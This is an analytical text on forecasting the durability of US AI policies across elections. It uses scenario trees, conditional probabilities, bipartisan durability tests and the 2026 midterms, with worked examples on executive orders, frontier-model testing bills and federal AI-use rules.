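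These events also suggest a change to the survival formula, which assumes that political risk comes at the moment of a hostile turnover. This assumption fits the first six months of Trump's term fairly well, when the administration revoked the orders, abandoned the export rule and renamed the institute. But it would have missed the events of 2026, when the centre lost two directors and its freedom to publish. An analyst measuring functional survival should therefore use a higher ordinary hazard, *h*, for an office whose work the White House cares about, even in years without an election.

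### Why a dozen policies are close to one observation

The same president, advisers and election result affected every policy in the table, so the rows are not separate tests, and adding more policies from the same transition would not solve this. If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, Biden's order would probably have remained in force, the export rule might have taken effect and the institute would probably have kept its name.

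A standard calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the outcomes of *n* policies each have variance σ², and any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ², so the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

For *m* independent policies it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

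With 12 policies, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 5.7 independent observations, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 1.8, and a correlation of 0.8 leaves 1.2. Adding policies barely helps when the correlation is high. At 0.8, even a thousand policies would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent observations. Measuring the correlation would require comparing several transitions, so the 2025 transition alone is not enough, but one document revoked 78 measures, which suggests that the correlation is not small.

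One observation can still change a forecast. Suppose an analyst thought it equally likely that *r*, the chance that a hostile turnover leads to repeal of a contested AI order, was 5% or 50%. A revocation is ten times as likely at the higher value, so after seeing one, the analyst should give that value a 91% probability, which raises the average estimate of *r* from about 28% to 46%. Counting three policy endings from the same transition as independent observations would raise the probability of the higher value to 99.9%, which is far too confident.

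Even the more modest update is valid only if the analyst chose the case before knowing the result. Biden's executive order on AI is famous partly because Trump revoked it. The controls on chip sales to China that Biden introduced in 2022 were also in force when power changed hands, and the Trump administration kept them while loosening some of the limits. An analyst who started from policies remembered for being revoked would miss such cases.

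Comparing policies within the transition is more useful because it holds the president constant. Trump ended the main order on his first day, the export rule lost its effect after 113 days, the institute changed its name after 134 days, and the statute continued. This sequence matches how hard each policy was to undo legally, but with so few policies of each type, it could also reflect how much the new administration disliked them.

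Single cases mainly show what is possible, not how often it happens. The export rule shows that a regulation can stay in the code while having no effect, and the institute's history shows that an office can outlive the order it served and then lose influence under the same president. The next change of party in the White House could come in January 2029, when a Democratic president would inherit Executive Order 14409, the September accord and possibly a testing centre with its own statute.

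## Scenario trees that branch at elections

A scenario tree sets out uncertain events in the order in which they happen and follows a policy through each combination of outcomes. This separates cases that a single survival rate would average together. For example, nobody can know in December 2026 who will inherit Executive Order 14409 in January 2029, and the order might be fairly safe under one possible president and in serious danger under another.

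A chance node is a point in the tree where something uncertain happens, such as an election. Each possible result has its own branch, and the probabilities of these branches add up to 100%. An election-conditional branch is a part of the tree that applies only if a given election has a particular result.

After the first node, every probability in the tree is a conditional probability, which means the probability of one event given that another has happened. The probability of B given A is written P(B | A), and the chance that both happen is

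P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. Only one path can happen, so adding the probabilities of all the paths that end with the policy in force gives the policy's chance of survival.

### A tree for a federal AI law

Suppose Congress is considering a law that would make developers test their most powerful models before release, and an analyst wants to estimate the chance that the law is in force at the end of 2030. The analyst first lists the offices that could end it: the presidency, the House and the Senate. Courts could also strike the law down, but federal judges don't face elections, so that risk belongs in the ordinary hazard.

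The next step is to date each election by when its winners take office. Members of Congress elected in November 2028 take their seats on 3 January 2029, and the president takes office on 20 January. The November 2030 midterms fall before the end date, but their winners do not take office until January 2031, so the tree needs only the 2028 election.

Three offices with two possible winners each would give eight branches. The three tend to change hands together, so this example branches only on the president's party and includes control of Congress in the estimated chance of repeal. It assumes a 40% chance that the law is enacted before the election and a 55% chance that the White House changes party, which is the rate since 1948.

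The analyst then estimates the chance that the law is repealed by the end of 2030 under each result, here 10% after a change of party and 3% otherwise. These invented figures are low because repeal would normally need 60 senators. To get the overall chance of repeal, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch that ends in repeal and adds the products.

| Path | Calculation | Probability | In force at the end of 2030? |
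|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.60 | 60.0% | No |
| Law enacted, party changes, law kept | 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.90 | 19.8% | Yes |
| Law enacted, party changes, law repealed | 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.10 | 2.2% | No |
| Law enacted, same party, law kept | 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.97 | 17.5% | Yes |
| Law enacted, same party, law repealed | 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.03 | 0.5% | No |

The two paths marked "yes" add up to about 37%. That total leaves out the possibility that a new Congress passes the law in 2029 or 2030, which would need another node on the "no law" path.

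### Which branches to prune

Pruning a tree means removing or merging branches that hardly affect the result. If the analyst deletes both repeal branches, the chance that the law is in force rises from 37% to 40%. The chance of enactment affects the result far more. Setting it to 20% gives a 19% chance that the law is in force, and setting it to 60% gives a 56% chance.

A short formula shows how much a node matters. Let *q* be the chance that the White House changes party, *a* the chance that the policy is in force if it does, and *b* the chance if it does not. Before the election, the forecast is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. News of a change moves the forecast to *a*, a shift of (1 − *q*)|*a* − *b*|, while news of no change shifts it by *q*|*a* − *b*|. Weighting each shift by its probability gives an expected shift of

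2*q*(1 − *q*)|*a* − *b*|.

The formula works for any node with two outcomes. For the AI law, learning who won the 2028 election would shift the forecast by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 45 for learning whether Congress had enacted the law.

An existing executive order has no enactment node, and a new president can revoke it without Congress. Suppose a contested order has a 50% chance of being revoked by the end of 2030 if the White House changes party and a 10% chance if it does not. The order's overall chance of survival is 68%, and the election result would move that forecast up or down by about 20 points.

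| Node | Chance the policy is in force under each result | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment, for the AI law | 93% if enacted, 0% if not | 45 points |
| 2028 election, for the AI law | 36% after a change, 39% otherwise | 1.4 points |
| 2028 election, for a contested executive order | 50% after a change, 90% otherwise | 20 points |
| 2028 election, for an average executive order | 87% after a change, 91% otherwise | 2 points |

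The last row uses the revocation rates implied by Lowande and Poznansky's data. For an order that nobody much dislikes, the analyst can prune the election branch almost as safely as for the law. The analyst therefore needs to know more than a policy's legal form to decide where the tree should branch.

The example also assumes that a change of party makes repeal of the law more likely, but the opposite may be true. Any AI law enacted before 2029 would come from a Democratic Congress and would need either Donald Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A Democrat who won in 2028 would inherit a law that Democrats had largely written, so a Republican successor might be the greater threat. Swapping the two repeal rates raises the answer only from 37% to 38%, so the analyst can prune the branch without settling which party is more likely to repeal the law.

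Analysts can put the effort saved into the enactment node, for example by splitting it into the chance that Congress sends a bill to the president (say 60%) and the chance that he then signs it or Congress overrides his veto (say two-thirds). Multiplying the two gives the 40%. Evidence about Republican senators mostly affects the first estimate, and evidence about Trump mostly affects the second.

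Pruning by expected shift suits a screen that ranks goals by expected value, but it can seriously distort results under the best-worst-case rule, which ignores probability. It could remove a path with a 2% chance in which a hostile government repeals the law and also bars states from testing models, even though that path might have the lowest rating in the row and so decide the result.

### Where the probabilities come from

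Base rates, polls and market prices can provide an estimate of the chance that the White House changes party. The chance that Congress enacts an AI law is harder to estimate. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted 298 bills on AI governance and use introduced in Congress between January 2017 and mid-2024, and none had become a comprehensive AI law. That record suggests caution, but it is a weak guide to 2027 because many of the bills were rivals or near-copies, and 183 of them appeared only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which left Congress little time to act.

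An analyst will often have to ask experts what would happen to the policy under each election result. The experts should answer separately before any discussion, and each question should be worded so that nobody can dispute the answer later. "Will Congress weaken the law?" is too vague, while "Will Congress remove the duty to test models before release by 31 December 2030?" can be settled by reading the statute. It also helps to ask for the overall probability as a check. If the experts give the law a 60% chance of being in force but their branch estimates imply 37%, they need to reconsider one or the other.

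Prediction markets can provide conditional probabilities too. In a conditional market, people bet on whether a policy will survive if a given party wins, and everyone gets their money back if that party loses. An analyst can also divide one ordinary market price by another. If a contract that pays a dollar when a Democrat wins and the policy survives costs 27.5 cents, and one that pays a dollar when a Democrat wins costs 55 cents, the implied chance that the policy survives under a Democrat is 27.5 / 55, or 50%. Dividing magnifies errors, so a mistake of 5 cents in the first price moves the result by 9 percentage points.

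The Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for choosing the nodes in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), then drew up 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views on AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which showed how informative each question was about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The group of forecasters was small, and extinction by 2100 is a much more distant outcome than the fate of a law. Still, the study supports choosing nodes by how much they would change the forecast, even if other events attract more attention.

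### How the forecasts of 2024 turned out

Before the 2024 election, several commentators described what would happen to Joe Biden's AI policies under each winner, in effect drawing a small scenario tree without numbers. Brookings expected Kamala Harris to keep most of the policies, with Biden's 2023 order on AI as a guide. It expected Trump to rescind the order, as he had promised, and thought the most significant effect would be the end of developers' reporting duties.

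A few days before the 2024 election, Wang (2024), in *One Year Into Biden's AI Order*, separated the order's tasks with deadlines, many of which agencies had already finished, from long-term work such as recruiting AI specialists. She expected revocation to hurt the long-term work most. Just after the election, the law firm Clifford Chance reported in *AI Pulse Check* fears that the AI Safety Institute might close if Trump repealed the order. More than 60 companies, non-profits and universities had asked Congress to pass a law before the end of 2024 to protect the institute, but Congress did not.

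| Expectation if Trump won | Where it appeared | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| He would rescind the order | Brookings | Correct, on his first day |
| The reporting duties would end | Brookings | Correct |
| Controls on chip technology for China would continue or tighten | Brookings | Partly wrong: many continued, but he loosened limits on chip sales |
| Voluntary company commitments might suit him | Brookings | Correct, after 20 months |
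| Long-term tasks would suffer more than finished ones | Wang | Broadly correct |
| The AI Safety Institute might close | Clifford Chance | It stayed open under new names |

The forecasts were best where Trump had stated his plans. Brookings reasonably based its view of export controls on his first term, when he had restricted sales to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, but in December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A branch labelled "Republican president" cannot capture such a change,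 so the analyst should allow for more than one outcome even after the election.

Wang's distinction also had exceptions. She listed the order's call for four new national AI research institutes among the work at risk, but federal funding for such institutes continued under Trump. The research already had support from both parties, so it did not depend on the order.

These commentaries are difficult to score because they used words such as "likely" and "could". A forecaster who said "likely" and meant 55% deserves less credit for predicting the revocation than one who meant 95%. Harris lost, so nobody can check the forecasts about her presidency. Conditional forecasts can be checked only if their condition occurs, and a good record on the branches that happened is only indirect evidence about the others.

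### Why a conditional probability is not an effect

Suppose experts give a federal AI law a 45% chance of passing if a Democrat wins the next presidential election and a 38% chance if a Republican wins. Who wins might still have no effect on the law's chances, despite the 7-point difference.

In an invented example, there is a 30% chance of a serious AI accident before the election. An accident raises the law's chance of passing from 30% to 70%, whoever wins. It also raises the Democrat's chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

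The Democrat's chance of winning is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 56%. The chance that the Democrat wins and the law passes is 0.21 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 25.2%, so the law's chance of passing given a Democratic win is 25.2 / 56 = 45%. The same calculation for a Republican win gives 16.8 / 44 = 38%. The gap is entirely due to an accident being more likely to have happened if the Democrat won (37.5%) than if the Republican won (about 20%).

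Conditional probabilities are still right for forecasting whether a law will exist, and a charity that takes election results as given can use them in a screen. A donor deciding whether to spend money on an election instead needs to know the effect of the result. Comparing narrow wins with narrow losses, as Marx and colleagues do, comes closer to measuring that effect, because an accident before the vote should be about equally common on either side of a near-tie. A forecaster without such data can add the accident to the tree as a separate node before the election, then estimate the law's chances for each winner with and without an accident.

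### AI can change elections

In the November 2026 midterms, AI affected votes most directly in local contests over data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings on large industrial projects. Other trackers counted 45 or 46 measures. Many of the measures were narrower than a ban, and several applied only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts of power, or for a fixed period, such as 180 days.

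Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). A ban on large facilities won 79% of the vote in Sunbury, and restrictions in Perry won 87%. *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (WVXU, 2026) attributes much of the support to rising electricity bills, along with worries about noise, pollution and water. The Democrat Sherrod Brown won his Senate race in Ohio after building his campaign around opposition to data centres and calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers".

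Whether AI changed the national result is much less clear. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, put the share at 1%. Yet 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important.

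Neither question measures how many votes AI changed. In Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to favour the Democrat, but many may already have been Democrats who had heard their candidate talk about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the polls better, though an effect of one or two points could still decide a close Senate race.

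Campaigns, mostly Republican ones, also spent more than $187 million on advertisements made with AI, but there is little sign that these changed the result, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

Politics may in turn affect AI capabilities, since limits on data centres could restrict the computing power available for training. Before the vote, more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due to open by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. WVXU expects Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead largely as planned. But the effect of bans could grow. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned American expansion.

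A screen that multiplies an AI scenario by a separate election probability ignores these links. Suppose there is a 40% chance of fast, disruptive AI progress before November 2028, and that voters would blame the party in power for the disruption, so the White House has a 70% chance of changing party after fast progress and a 45% chance after slow progress. The overall chance of a change is still 55%, and the contested executive order from the earlier example still has a 68% chance of surviving, but that chance is 62% in the fast scenario and 72% in the slow one. If the order is mainly useful when AI advances quickly, using 68% in both columns overstates its value. The analyst can avoid this by placing the AI node before the election node and estimating the election probabilities separately on each branch.

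An approaching election can also change a bill's prospects before anyone votes. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, reported that House Democrats signalled strong opposition to one AI bill partly because they did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company disclosed attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. Democrats responded with loud demands for regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*

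### Predictions for AI law after the midterms

Forecasts for the enactment node differed after the Democratic victory. The day after the vote, Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argued that Democrats would need only four Republican senators and that the scale of the defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. He treated the president's signature as a separate, less certain step, but thought the election result made it more likely too.

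A legal commentary in the National Law Review also expects frontier AI bills to gain momentum, but stresses Trump's veto, the Senate filibuster's 60-vote threshold and disagreement among Democrats over licensing, liability and tax. It warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle and considers narrower bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and chip export controls, more likely to pass. The Cato Institute likewise expects friction with the White House and says activity may shift to the states. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

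These forecasts need fixed terms before anyone can score them. "Passes" could mean passage by the House, passage by both chambers or final enactment. The FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill, so the comparison should use the original text. In the table, a qualifying law sets binding safety standards, requires testing of the most powerful models and lets the government block their release. The deadlines are one reasonable reading of the forecasts, and the last is the date of the next presidential election.

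| Event | Deadline | Hashim | National Law Review commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers pass a qualifying bill | 30 April 2027 | Expects it | Sees serious obstacles |
| A qualifying bill becomes law | 30 April 2027 | More likely than before, but not guaranteed | Unlikely without Republican support or a larger bill to carry it |
| A qualifying bill becomes law | 7 November 2028 | Implied to be more likely still | May remain out of reach without a major AI incident |
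| A law on chip exports or children's online safety takes effect | 7 November 2028 | No forecast | Among the measures with the best odds |

Neither side gave probabilities, so a reader who wants to score the predictions has to supply them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast for the first row scores 0.16 if both chambers pass a bill and 0.36 if they don't. A 15% forecast scores 0.72 if they pass one and 0.02 if they don't.

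By early December there was some news for each side. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. But the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not qualify in the table. Lau and colleagues report that a cross-party House caucus on AI safety has attracted more than two dozen members.

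The three proposals still have little Republican support. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, has a Republican sponsor. She sits in the House, but Democrats are short of votes in the Senate. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, had not joined the new version. Incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. All three proposals will need to start again when the new Congress meets in January.

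The president's signature may be easier to get than the National Law Review commentary suggests. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles advanced models. A president who wants to keep that power over releases might accept a law that secures it, though he might equally prefer to use it without Congress setting the terms. Overall, the evidence makes a 40% chance of enactment by the 2028 election defensible, but it looks considerably less likely that both chambers will pass a strong bill by the end of April.

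The election branch pruned earlier might also need to be restored, depending on when the SAFE AI Act becomes law. Most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the government would receive emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. If the act became law in April 2027, its main duties would begin in October 2028, a few weeks before the election. If it became law after July 2027, they would begin under the next president, who would choose the officials to write the standards and decide how strictly to enforce them. The statute would probably still be in force at the end of 2030 whoever won, but whether anyone was testing models under it could depend heavily on the election.

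## Tests of whether a policy can survive under either party

An AI testing law is less at risk from an election if both parties want the testing to continue. A bipartisan durability test checks whether a policy would probably survive under either major party. Analysts can use the result in a screen to estimate *r*, the chance that a hostile turnover leads to repeal. Historical averages for *r* cover thousands of policies that few people noticed, so analysts need a way to judge whether a particular AI policy is more or less likely to be repealed than most.

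### Five tests and a scoring sheet

| Test | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Votes or sponsors from both parties | Roll-call votes and lists of sponsors | More than half of each party's members voted for it, in a committee or a full chamber. Before any vote, each party supplies at least ten sponsors |
| Support among both parties' voters | Polls on the specific policy, split by party | At least half of each party's voters support it, and the gap is no more than 20 percentage points |
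| Survival through an earlier turnover | The rules before and after, and records of the work | Opponents have had the power to end it for at least a year, and its main work continues |
| Role reversal | Surveys or interviews that vary which party holds the power | At least half of each party's respondents support it whichever party runs it |
| Costly repeal | Contracts, spending and lobbying records | Organised groups with influence in each party would lose from repeal and have publicly defended the policy |

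The analyst marks each test as a pass, a fail or unknown. The cut-offs are judgements, and a small change could turn a favoured policy's fail into a pass, so it is best to set them before looking at the evidence.

Role reversal needs the most new research. Suppose Congress is considering a power to block the release of dangerous AI models. A Democrat who likes the idea may be picturing officials chosen by a Democratic president, and a Republican who likes it may be picturing officials chosen by Donald Trump. A pollster can test for this by randomly assigning respondents to read one of two descriptions, identical except that a Democratic president appoints the officials in one and a Republican president does in the other. With 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans in each group, the difference in each party's support between the two versions has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

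The last test requires influence in each party because a group allied with only one party loses much of its influence when it leaves office, which is when the policy most needs defending.

For a policy that a president can end alone, an analyst might set *r* at 50% if the policy passes none or one of the tests, 20% if it passes two or three, and 5% if it passes four or five. These values are invented, though 5% and 50% match the ends of the range suggested earlier for contested executive orders. In the earlier example of a testing office that must last eight years, the office's chances of survival would be 51%, 72% and 82%, respectively. If some answers are unknown, the analyst can count them all as fails, then all as passes, and see whether the preferred goal changes.

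### From broad support to a longer life

The argument that broad support at enactment makes a policy last has four premises:

1. Lawmakers who vote for a policy approve of it.
2. Their party still approves when it next takes power.
3. A party that approves of a policy will not end it.
4. Broad support does not make the policy more likely to end for other reasons.

If all four are true, a change of party adds little risk. Each is plausible but has exceptions.

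Lawmakers often vote for a package of measures. The National AI Initiative Act passed inside a defence bill, so we can infer little from the votes about what members thought of AI research. Support can also fade as new members replace old ones, or when a party's leader opposes the policy.

Even when the parties keep agreeing with each other, they can agree to repeal a policy they passed together. The No Child Left Behind Act, which made American states test schoolchildren every year, passed the Senate in 2001 with 87 votes. By 2015 both parties disliked its penalties for struggling schools, and 85 senators voted to replace it. The new law kept the yearly tests but let states make most of the decisions about how to use the results.

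Broad support can also carry risks, because sponsors sometimes win votes by leaving a policy vague or underfunded. An office with a small budget and an unclear purpose may have few defenders when Congress looks for savings, even if it has few opponents.

To measure how common broad support is, the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee studied recorded votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2016. In every Congress of that period, more than 71% of the minority party's House members voted for these bills on average. For landmark laws the average was 66%, and it fell below half only in the Congresses of 1993–1994 and 2009–2010. They found little sign that minority-party support declined as the parties became more polarized.

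Passing the first test is weak evidence of unusual durability, since most laws pass it. Failing it is more informative because fewer laws do. On average, a majority of the minority party voted against only 32% of landmark laws in the House and 19% in the Senate.

Curry and Lee's other results suggest that support from both parties matters even more for passing a law than for keeping it. They listed 254 priorities of the majority parties in Congress from 1985 to 2016. The majority got nothing on 49% of them, some of what it wanted on about 31%, and most of what it wanted on 20%. Only 22% of the priorities that became law passed over the opposition of most of the minority party in both chambers. A screen that gives a bill credit for having sponsors from both parties should therefore raise its estimated chance of adoption more than its estimated chance of survival.

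### Why rivals might leave each other's policies alone

Parties that take turns in power may show restraint even when they disagree on policy. Dixit, Grossman and Gul, in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, modelled two parties that divide a fixed pie in every period. The party in power decides the shares, and power shifts between them at random, with odds that depend on their current strength. A governing party may leave its rival a share because it expects similar treatment when it loses power.

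A simplified version with invented numbers shows when this works. Each party has an even chance of winning each election, and a share *s* of the pie is worth √*s* to it, so each additional slice is worth less than the one before. An even split gives each party √0.5, or about 0.71, every term. If the winner always takes everything, each party gets 1 when in power and 0 when out of power, which averages 0.5.

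Let *δ* be the weight a party gives to the next term relative to this one. A governing party that breaks the deal gets 1 now and an average of 0.5 in every later term. Expressed as an average per term, keeping the deal is better when

0.71 ≥ (1 − *δ*) × 1 + *δ* × 0.5,

which requires *δ* to be at least 0.59. A party that cares much less than that about the next term will grab everything now.

A party with an 80% chance of winning each election would not accept an even split, however patient it was, because taking everything whenever it won would give it 80% on average. Compromise is easier when both parties expect to lose fairly often, as American parties have since 1948.

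The published version of the theory, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), adds that supermajority requirements can reduce compromise. The simplified model shows one way this could happen. If a rule guarantees the losing party 20% of the pie, a party that breaks the deal gets less now (√0.8, or 0.89), but it also faces milder retaliation, and its later payoff averages 0.67. The required *δ* rises from 0.59 to 0.84, so a party has to be more patient to keep the deal.

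The Senate's 60-vote threshold could have a similar effect. It forces the parties to bargain over statutes, but because it protects the losing side, it may weaken both parties' reasons for restraint elsewhere. A party could therefore vote for a bipartisan AI law and still revoke every AI order the other party's president had signed. The model is less suited to AI accidents because it assumes that one party's gain is always the other's loss, and accidents would harm both parties' voters.

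A governing party can also protect a policy by making it hard for successors to misuse. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) starts from the view that politicians who expect to lose office "insulate" their agencies by limiting what officials may decide. This makes an agency harder to sabotage but less effective. In the working-paper version, de Figueiredo objects that such theories ignore differences in groups' chances of winning elections.

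Suppose a flexible AI testing office is worth 10 a year under a friendly government and nothing under a hostile one. A rigid office, whose tests Congress has written into statute, is worth 6 a year under either. A party that expects to govern less than 60% of the time prefers the rigid office, because it expects the flexible one to be worth less than 6 a year on average.

Insulation has a bigger drawback in AI than in most fields, because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. If the rigid office were worth only 2 a year, a party would prefer it only if it expected to govern less than 20% of the time.

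De Figueiredo also found that where few offices can block a change, rival groups are most likely to cooperate when they are least sure who will win. That result fits Britain better than the United States, where the president, either chamber of Congress or a large Senate minority can usually stop a bill.

### Rules for the government's own use of AI

The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI have been through two changes of party in the White House. Donald Trump issued a set of principles near the end of his first term, and the Office of Management and Budget under Joe Biden turned them into binding safeguards in a 2024 memo. The office's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced that memo.

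Friedler and Selbst compared the two memos in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (2025) and found that the new one kept most of the old one's structure. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) reached the same conclusion. The table combines their findings.

| Requirement | Biden's memo, 2024 | Trump's memo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risky uses of AI | Separate categories for rights and safety | One "high-impact" category |
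| Test, assess and monitor those uses | Yes | Yes |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a chief AI officer in each agency | Yes | Yes |
| Allow exemptions | Yes | Yes, but agencies must disclose them |
| Reduce unfairness that the law does not forbid | Yes | No |
| Notify people affected by a high-impact system | Yes | No |
| Deadline for compliance | December 2024 | April 2026 |

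Trump's officials kept the parts of the memo that both administrations wanted and dropped the ones that mattered mainly to Democrats. A single score for the whole memo would hide this difference, so an analyst should score a policy's provisions separately.

The continuity came from a legal requirement as well as agreement. The budget office says the AI in Government Act of 2020 required it to issue the memo, so it could not leave agencies without guidance. An executive policy that no statute required would have been easier to abandon.

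It is harder to tell whether the safeguards still work as intended. According to an official fact sheet reported on by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, chief AI officers would now serve as "change agents and AI advocates". In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found that the council where these officers meet had kept its form, but that its purpose had moved from coordinating responsible use to speeding up adoption.

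Denford and colleagues also report that 89% of the Trump council's members had their previous job in government, compared with 19% of Biden's. That comparison is weak because they classified Biden's members by their last job before joining and Trump's by their current one. A better check would be to count the high-impact systems that agencies changed or shut down because of the rules.

The written rules pass the turnover test, but one survival should lower an estimate of *r* only a little. Suppose, as before, that an analyst thinks *r* is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. A policy survives a hostile turnover 95% of the time if *r* is 5%, and 50% of the time if *r* is 50%. Seeing it survive raises the probability that *r* is 5% from 50% to 66%, and lowers the average estimate from about 28% to 21%. A repeal would have raised the average to 46%.

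### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Few AI questions have produced wider agreement, if votes are the only measure.

The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after his compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Many Democrats wanted states to regulate AI companies, while some Republicans mainly wanted to protect states' powers or particular laws on children and musicians. They could all oppose the moratorium without supporting the same state law.

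Five months later, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The vote was therefore decent evidence that the Senate would reject a broad moratorium, but poor evidence that the federal government would leave state laws alone. An analyst should write down exactly what a vote decided before using it to score a policy.

### What voters in each party think

In NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk. The 26-point gap suggests that the issue mattered more to Democrats. It does not measure disagreement over policy, since a voter who wanted more data centres could give the same answer as one who wanted fewer.

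A gap in how much each party's voters care about an issue could still affect whether a policy lasts. The party whose voters care much less may be able to repeal the policy without upsetting many of its own supporters, even if most of them mildly approve of it.

Polls on whether people would accept a data centre nearby are closer to what the voter test requires. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans, and large majorities of voters overall, opposed one in their area. An earlier Politico and Public First poll found less agreement, with 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposing a data centre within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Trump's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

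Opposition to local data centres would fail the voter test on the earlier poll, because fewer than half of Trump's voters shared it, but it might pass on the CBS poll. The polls differ in date, wording and sample, so comparing them cannot show whether Republican opinion changed. Even so, an analyst should not rely on either one alone.

There is less evidence on rules for AI models. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, according to the National Law Review. If the two parties were the same size, that total could come from 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, which would pass, or from 90% and 42%, which would fail. "More regulation" could mean anything from labels on AI images to a ban on the largest models.

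Politicians sometimes disagree about issues on which their voters agree. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Democrats had less to gain from the issue because candidates in both parties had turned against data centres. Trump, however, kept praising them. If a president can end a policy alone, the views of the likely presidential candidates may matter more than a poll of voters.

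### Scoring current proposals

The tests distinguish fairly clearly between two AI bills before Congress, one that would write the federal testing centre into law and the SAFE AI Act, which would let a regulator block dangerous models. The table also includes scores for the government-use rules.

| Test | Government-use rules | Bill for the testing centre | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes or sponsors | Unknown: Congress did not vote on the memos | Pass: a House committee backed it unanimously | Fail: one Republican sponsor |
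| Voters | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Earlier turnover | Pass, on the written rules | Unclear: the centre still tests models but has lost independence | Unknown: not yet law |
| Role reversal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Costly repeal | Unknown | Probably a pass: AI companies have asked Congress to support the centre | Fail: nobody depends on it yet |

The government-use rules get between one and five passes, depending on whether the unknown answers count as fails or passes, so *r* could be anywhere from 50% to 5%. A role-reversal survey would probably be most useful for the SAFE AI Act, because each party would be giving the other the power to block a company's product.

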